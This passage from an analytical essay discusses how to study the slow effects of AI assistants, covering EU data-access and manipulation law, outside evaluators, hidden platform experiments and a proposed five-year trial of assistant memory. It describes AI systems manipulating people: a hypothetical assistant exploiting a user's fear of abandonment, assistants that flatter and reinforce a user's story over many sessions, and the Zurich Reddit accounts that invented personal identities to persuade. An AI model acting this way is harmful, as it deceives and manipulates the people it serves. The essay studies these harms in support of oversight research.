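The route covers only services the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the company for public data, such as posts anyone can read, but they need a regulator's approval for internal data, such as records of what a feed showed each user.

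Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists the conditions for access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must show that they need the requested data, for the requested period, to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or a measure against one. Such risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

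Applicants send their request through an online portal to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision, and for most big platforms that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, and the company must provide the data by the date given in that request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

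Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be only advisory. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish. *If at first you don't succeed*, their paper on the request, advises applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start.

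Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had still approved none, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

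Access to public data has gone better, but it varies by platform. Bruns notes elsewhere that, in figures researchers reported themselves, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms can't use prices to keep researchers out or contracts to forbid them from collecting public data automatically.

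The EU's list of designated services covers only some of those that influence partner choice, careers and beliefs. It includes the big social networks and LinkedIn, but no dating service. The EU added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 as a "very large online search engine", because the law has no category for assistants. Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* says it is the first generative AI service among the 28 designated services and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

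The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. If Hanna asks ChatGPT whether to move in with Tomas and it answers without searching the web, the conversation may fall outside the data that researchers can request. The Commission will have to settle such questions as it supervises OpenAI.

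Article 40 gives researchers access to existing data but no power to start a trial. They could ask for records of trials a company has already run, and Weller reported that researchers had requested this kind of data while the rules were being drafted. Records of a platform's holdout groups would be more useful than a far larger number of ordinary posts, though researchers would still need other sources of data on marriages and beliefs. To study partner choice, they would also have to explain why it is a systemic risk.

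### Two European rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

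In the earlier example, an assistant exploits Hanna's fear of abandonment to keep her single. A regulator would need the company's instructions or training records to identify the technique, and conversation logs to show that the assistant used it on her. A randomised trial would be the best evidence that the technique changes decisions like hers. The regulator would also need evidence of harm, but likely harm is enough, so it wouldn't have to wait years for the harm to occur. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time.

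Gradual influence is hardest to prove for any one person. If a technique changed the decisions of 1 per cent of a million users, a large trial could show that about 10,000 people had decided differently, but nobody could say which ones. The ban covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as an individual's, so this kind of statistical evidence could matter, though it is uncertain whether courts will accept it.

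Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began in August 2026. Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect.

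The evidence under the code is mostly about the model. A developer can test how persuasive its model is before release, and then monitor its use. A one-hour persuasion test could satisfy an assessor without showing whether the effect lasts a month, so measuring gradual influence would require follow-up surveys or a holdout. The definition also fits some slow effects badly because it involves strategy and targeting. For example, an assistant that flatters everyone could make thousands of people a little less willing to apologise to their partners without having a strategy or targeting anyone.

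### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently let outside organisations work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

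OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's staff at Anthropic should be in a stronger position than Meta's academic partners were, because they work among the company's own staff and depend less on somebody volunteering the right fact. But these organisations specialise in what models can do, how they work internally and whether they deceive their developers. Neither company appears to have asked them to study what happens to users. That work would require access to accounts over many months, permission to survey people and ideally a say in which users a company holds back from a new model. An evaluator with employee-like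 access could in principle look at old product tests, which would be an easy place to start.

### Experiments that users don't know about

Much of the strongest evidence comes from people who didn't know they were in a trial, and three disputes show where the objections lie.

In January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words (0.02 standard deviations). The study covered 689,003 people, none of whom had agreed to it beyond accepting Facebook's general terms. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.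 After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about consent.

OkCupid's test, in which the site gave some pairs false compatibility scores, became public a few weeks after the Facebook study. Rudder defended it by saying that every website experiments on its users. That defence works better for Facebook, whose feed always leaves out most posts, because the trial changed which ones were left out. OkCupid knowingly gave people false information about something they had asked it to judge, although it corrected the scores afterwards.

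In the third case, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, between November 2024 and March 2025. They used other AI models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts so that the accounts could tailor their arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43 per cent of them, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, in some cases that of a trauma counsellor or a survivor.

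The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team withdrew its draft paper. Other researchers can't properly reuse the experiment because the released comments don't show which model or strategy produced each one.

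One argument for hidden experiments is that companies already change their products for everyone all the time without asking. If a company doesn't know whether a new ranking makes people miserable, trying it on a random 1 per cent of users exposes fewer people to the risk and may show the company whether it does. Yet Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that many people object to a comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. Another argument for hiding an experiment is that participants who know about it can spoil the result, as may have happened in the trial that paid people to go without AI. Studying only volunteers would also miss people who never volunteer, who may be more easily influenced.

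But people who don't know about an experiment can't leave it or recognize it as the cause of a bad week. A company that tests a ranking for its own purposes may have no independent ethics review. Research done outside companies can also escape the rules. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes tests run through Facebook advertisements. A university ethics board decided that these were not human-subjects research because Meta gave the researchers only group totals. Every exposed deception also makes people more suspicious of honest research. On r/ChangeMyView, for example, members shared their real opinions with strangers and received invented life stories in reply.

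These arguments support different rules for different experiments. Randomly assigning people to one of two ordinary versions of a feed seems acceptable if the company says publicly that it runs such tests, lets people opt out, has outsiders review the risky ones and publishes the results. Experiments that lie to users or exploit their personal details need the users' agreement in advance. Users can agree without being told everything, as participants did in the eight-week trial of covert argument when they agreed to use a chatbot from researchers without being told what it would try to do.

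Secrecy is also of limited use for studying long-term influence. Without contacting users, the experimenters could count words in Facebook posts, messages on OkCupid, and, in the Zurich study, how often people publicly said they had changed their minds. The researchers would have had to contact those users to find out whether they still held the new opinion a year later, or had married or changed jobs.

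## What carries over to the oversight of AI assistants

Companies usually check whether an assistant is safe by examining what it writes. This works well when a reviewer can find the fault by reading a single reply, such as one that explains how to make a poison. It works less well for influence that builds up over hundreds of replies, each acceptable on its own.

### Harm that no single reply contains

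Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read only that reply would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts.

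Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such patterns "trajectory neglect". A gradual change in a person is harder to document than a dangerous answer, and it is hard to attribute to the assistant because the rest of the user's life is changing too. They conclude that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of an assistant's replies is not enough to call it safe for years of use.

Messages with much the same wording can mean different things depending on their timing. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first may only be curious, while the second may be getting worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports tests with simulated users in which harm emerged over a whole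 conversation, so filters that check one reply at a time would mostly miss it.

Denton and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, which rewards replies that people like immediately. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first, while the specialists' expertise gradually declined. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found similar harm much sooner, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with mathematics or reading, people gave up more easily and did worse on their own. Those experiments were too short to show whether the harm grows with months of use.

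The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, describes families who watched a relative rely on a chatbot more each week, lose sleep and withdraw from other people, sometimes until someone called the emergency services. These accounts show that a crisis can develop over weeks of use, but without a comparison group we can't tell how often the chatbot caused it.

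Li and colleagues say that social media research suggests which mechanisms to investigate in assistants but doesn't prove that repeated use is harmful. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause among several and that researchers struggle to trace a change in a person to a particular behaviour of a model. The argument shows only that tests of single replies can't rule out slow harm, which is equally true of tests of single television programmes. It gives little reason to expect the harm to be large.

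### The case that the fears are exaggerated

The long-run effects measured so far are mostly small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that nine years of advertisements made no detectable difference to how much people valued Facebook. In the trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot hardly moved opinions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the updated report on the four-week ChatGPT trial found no significant effects of the versions people were assigned.

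People have also feared new media before. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes the work of Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Eighteenth-century critics had worried about addiction to novels. Orben notes that people who doubt such fears are routinely told that the true effects will take more time to become clear. That reply is hard to refute because anyone can repeat it after every reassuring study, and the trajectory argument can easily be defended in the same way. Its supporters should therefore say in advance which result, after how many years, would change their minds.

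However, history is weaker evidence than it seems. The fear of radio faded, but that doesn't show radio had no effect on children. Orben complains that researchers start again with each new technology and work too slowly to guide policy.

Other critics distinguish the ability to persuade from its use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it may be harder for persuasive systems to influence people outside a study, and Tadepalli sees no evidence that they do. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of state-linked workers using it to build false identities, but adds that these examples don't show how effective such influence is.

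Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, object to reviews that treat small or null results from trials as proof that concerns about social media are overstated. Most such trials can't measure what a technology does to a whole society.

The small effects are a good reason not to restrict assistants based on the trajectory argument alone. But they don't show how five years of using an assistant affects people, because no randomised trial of assistants has lasted even a year.

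### How assistants differ from feeds and matching platforms

A trial of an assistant has to solve some problems that trials of feeds and dating apps don't have:

| | Matching platform | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Profiles or vacancies that others also see | Posts that others also see | Text written for that user |
| What carries over between sessions | Likes, matches and filters | Accounts followed and past reactions | Facts and worries the user has mentioned, if memory is on |
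| Decisions it may affect | Choice of partner or job | Mainly opinions | Almost any |
| What can replace it in a trial | An older ranking | A chronological feed | An older model, or the same model without memory |

In a trial of an AI assistant, two users in the same group may never read the same sentence. Researchers can randomise which system writes the text, but to explain an effect they need to classify what it wrote, which introduces errors.

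The effects of an assistant's memory may take months to appear. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues was designed to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They also describe an earlier trial in which access to past conversations had no effect on emotional health, although it made users see the AI more as a friend. *MemUse* (2026) shows that people will tolerate random changes to memory settings for months, since its users averaged about 47 sessions over four months of such changes. But because each user tried many settings, the study can't measure the effect of using one setting for years.

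Researchers studying feed algorithms could compare them with a chronological feed, a simple alternative that involves no predictions about the user. An assistant has no equivalent, because someone or something must decide what to include in every answer. A trial can therefore only compare one assistant with another, or with no assistant.

Comparing people who use AI assistants with people who don't is becoming harder. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults say they use AI every day. Many people still use it rarely or never, but they may differ from daily users in other ways. By contrast, most American adults have never used a dating site or app.

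Developers also replace models quickly. The MemUse trial ran on GPT-4.1-mini, but the tests published with it already included GPT-5.4. By the end of a five-year trial of one model, nobody would still be using it, so a long trial should test a feature that developers keep from one model to the next.

### A five-year trial of memory

A company can withhold an assistant's memory feature without giving anybody a worse model. Suppose the maker of an assistant with a billion users recruits 90,000 adult users, about one in 11,000, who agree to be randomly assigned a date for getting memory. A third get it immediately, a third after one year and a third after five years. All three groups receive the same models and safety fixes, and anyone can switch memory on early or leave the study.

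Before the assignment, participants answer questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, life satisfaction and progress towards a goal they name. They also do a short reasoning task without AI. They repeat both every year, even if they have stopped using the assistant. At $5 each time, the payments would total at most $2.7 million. With separate permission, a statistical office links participants to employment and marriage records and returns only group totals.

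To calculate what the trial could detect, suppose 80 per cent of people answer the survey after one year and 50 per cent after five, and that their answers have a correlation with the baseline of 0.7 and then 0.5. Suppose also that 20,000 people in each group allow access to their records, that half of them are single, and that 15 per cent of people change employer and 3 per cent of single people marry each year. A comparison of the group that gets memory at once with the group that waits five years would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting these differences:

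| Outcome | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness or another survey scale | 0.018 SD | 0.028 SD |
| Has changed employer | 15 against 16 per cent | 55.6 against 57 per cent |
| Has married, if single at the start | 3 against 3.7 per cent | 14.1 against 15.5 per cent |

A year of data would show a change in the marriage rate only if it was very large, about a quarter. After five years, a lasting change of about a tenth would be detectable.

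The surveys become less precise as people drop out, but an effect that accumulates also gets larger. Suppose the assistant's memory makes people lonelier by 0.001 SD a week, a tenth of the weekly effect used in the earlier illustrations. If 90 per cent of the accumulated effect carries over from each week to the next, it levels off at 0.01 SD, which the trial would probably miss. If 99 per cent carries over, the effect is 0.041 SD after one year and 0.093 SD after five. If all of it carries over, the effect is 0.052 SD after one year and 0.26 SD after five. The trial could detect either of the last two effects in its first year, but it would need the later surveys to distinguish them.

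The group that gets memory after one year then differs from the first group only in having missed that year, so the remaining gap between them measures how much of the first year's effect lasts.

Some people in the five-year group will switch memory on early. If half the group does, the measured difference could shrink by up to half, from 0.093 SD to 0.047 SD, which the trial could still detect.

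Even a perfect result would apply only to memory. All three groups use the assistant, so the trial can't show what life would be like without one, or what happens to a society where nearly everyone has one.

### Deciding in advance what would count as a problem

The company and outside researchers would agree on the consequences before the trial began. For loneliness, they could set three rules:

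- If the 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above zero, outside researchers get the data and repeat the comparison with new volunteers.
- If it lies entirely above 0.05 SD, the company turns memory off by default until it has found and fixed the cause.
- If it lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 SD after five years, the company ends the trial and stops treating loneliness as a known risk of memory.

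The 0.05 SD threshold is half the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people went two weeks without AI. The margin of error would be about 0.013 SD in the first year and 0.02 SD in the fifth, so an estimate would have to be at least 0.063 SD and 0.07 SD, respectively, to satisfy the second rule. The third rule addresses Orben's point by preventing supporters of the trajectory argument from asking for more time indefinitely.

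Researchers should investigate a change in marriages or job moves before anyone restricts the assistant. If people whose assistant has memory changed jobs more often, they might have found better work or become restless. Researchers would need to look at their pay and ask them why they moved.

The company should test its remedy too. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label and by 13.1 points when it had a prominent "AI-generated" label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political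 persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), briefly warning people that chatbots can have motives and select their evidence also roughly halved persuasion.

Each experiment covered a single conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. Disclosing instructions would also do little to help if the assistant's memory made people lonelier by accident, because there would be no hidden purpose to reveal. In that case, the company might do better to let users see and delete what the assistant remembers.

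### Withholding a useful feature and collecting private data

Some participants would wait five years for memory, a feature that might help them. Consent makes this acceptable, provided people can change their minds and the company ends the delay if those with memory are clearly better off. But because participation is voluntary, the trial attracts people who don't mind going without memory, and memory may affect them less than it affects people who rely on it.

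Delaying new models would be harder to justify. A newer model may flatter users less, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on relationship questions, so people kept on the old one could miss an improvement in safety. A delay of a few months would reduce that risk but leave less time for a difference to build up.

Li and colleagues warn against using the search for slow harm to justify unlimited surveillance, since detecting a pattern may require someone's most sensitive history. The memory trial largely avoids this problem because its main comparison uses random assignment, surveys and records, so nobody has to read a conversation. It would not explain any effect it found. To look for the cause, researchers could ask some participants to donate conversations, or run simulated users through both versions. But Li and colleagues caution that a simulated user's distress is not evidence of distress in people.

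Linked records still reveal a good deal, and a person who consents at 25 may feel differently at 29, after a divorce. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets participants revise their permission during a study. The yearly survey is a natural time to ask again. More people would withdraw than if the company asked only once, which would make the estimates less precise.

Li and colleagues also consider the objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They would require less evidence for a tool that does one narrow task than for a personal adviser that remembers its users. The memory trial needn't delay a launch, because the company can release memory to everyone else on the first day.

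### False alarms and who chooses the outcomes

An assistant can affect almost any part of life, so researchers are tempted to measure everything. Testing five main outcomes after one year and again after five years makes ten tests, each of which could produce a false finding. If memory had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 40 per cent. With 40 tests, it would be 87 per cent.

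A significance threshold of 0.5 per cent for each of the ten tests would keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5 per cent. The smallest detectable effect on a survey scale would rise from 0.018 to 0.024 SD in the first year and from 0.028 to 0.036 SD in the fifth, which seems an acceptable loss of sensitivity. Researchers could examine other outcomes too, but a surprising result there would only justify a new test. Akbulut and colleagues similarly corrected for the number of outcomes they had named in advance and labelled the rest exploratory.

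A company that chose which outcomes to measure could avoid awkward ones. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had a recent tie to a large technology company that fell under the journal's disclosure rules, but only 20 per cent of the articles disclosed any tie. Such ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. The study can't prove that company money caused this pattern, since companies may simply work with people who already study those subjects.

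A company could also measure the wrong thing in good faith. Denton and colleagues point out that when recommender companies began to optimise for long-term value, they mostly measured it by whether users stayed. By that measure, someone who talks to an assistant every evening because he has lost touch with his friends counts as a success.

Outsiders should therefore choose the main outcomes, hold the assignment list and publish the results on a date fixed at the start. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias proposed in *Science* in 2025 that panels of the public or affected communities, or rapid expert groups they call "science courts", should decide how much evidence is needed to start testing remedies. According to the University of Cambridge, their proposal would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. This penalty would give companies a reason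 to cooperate, and it is reasonable as long as the lower standard applies only to testing a remedy, because a company's secrecy is poor evidence that its product does harm.

### Who decides which changes are bad

The panel would also have to decide which changes count as harm, and statistics alone can't settle that. In the experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. That could be a loss for someone with a patient sister but a relief for someone whose family mocks him. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments risk being paternalistic, since cultures and individuals disagree about what a good life is.

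The goals participants name at the start offer a partial answer. If Hanna writes that she wants to see her friends more often, and a year later she sees them less, the researchers can count that as a loss by her own standard. But she may have changed her priorities for a good reason, such as having a baby. The researchers could ask her each year whether she still holds the original goal, and report progress towards both that goal and any new one.

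If people randomly assigned an assistant with memory were more likely to give up the goal of seeing friends than people assigned one without it, that would show that memory had contributed. The panel would still have to judge whether those people had learned what they wanted or had come to expect less. Asking them wouldn't fully settle this, because the assistant's memory might also have influenced their answers.
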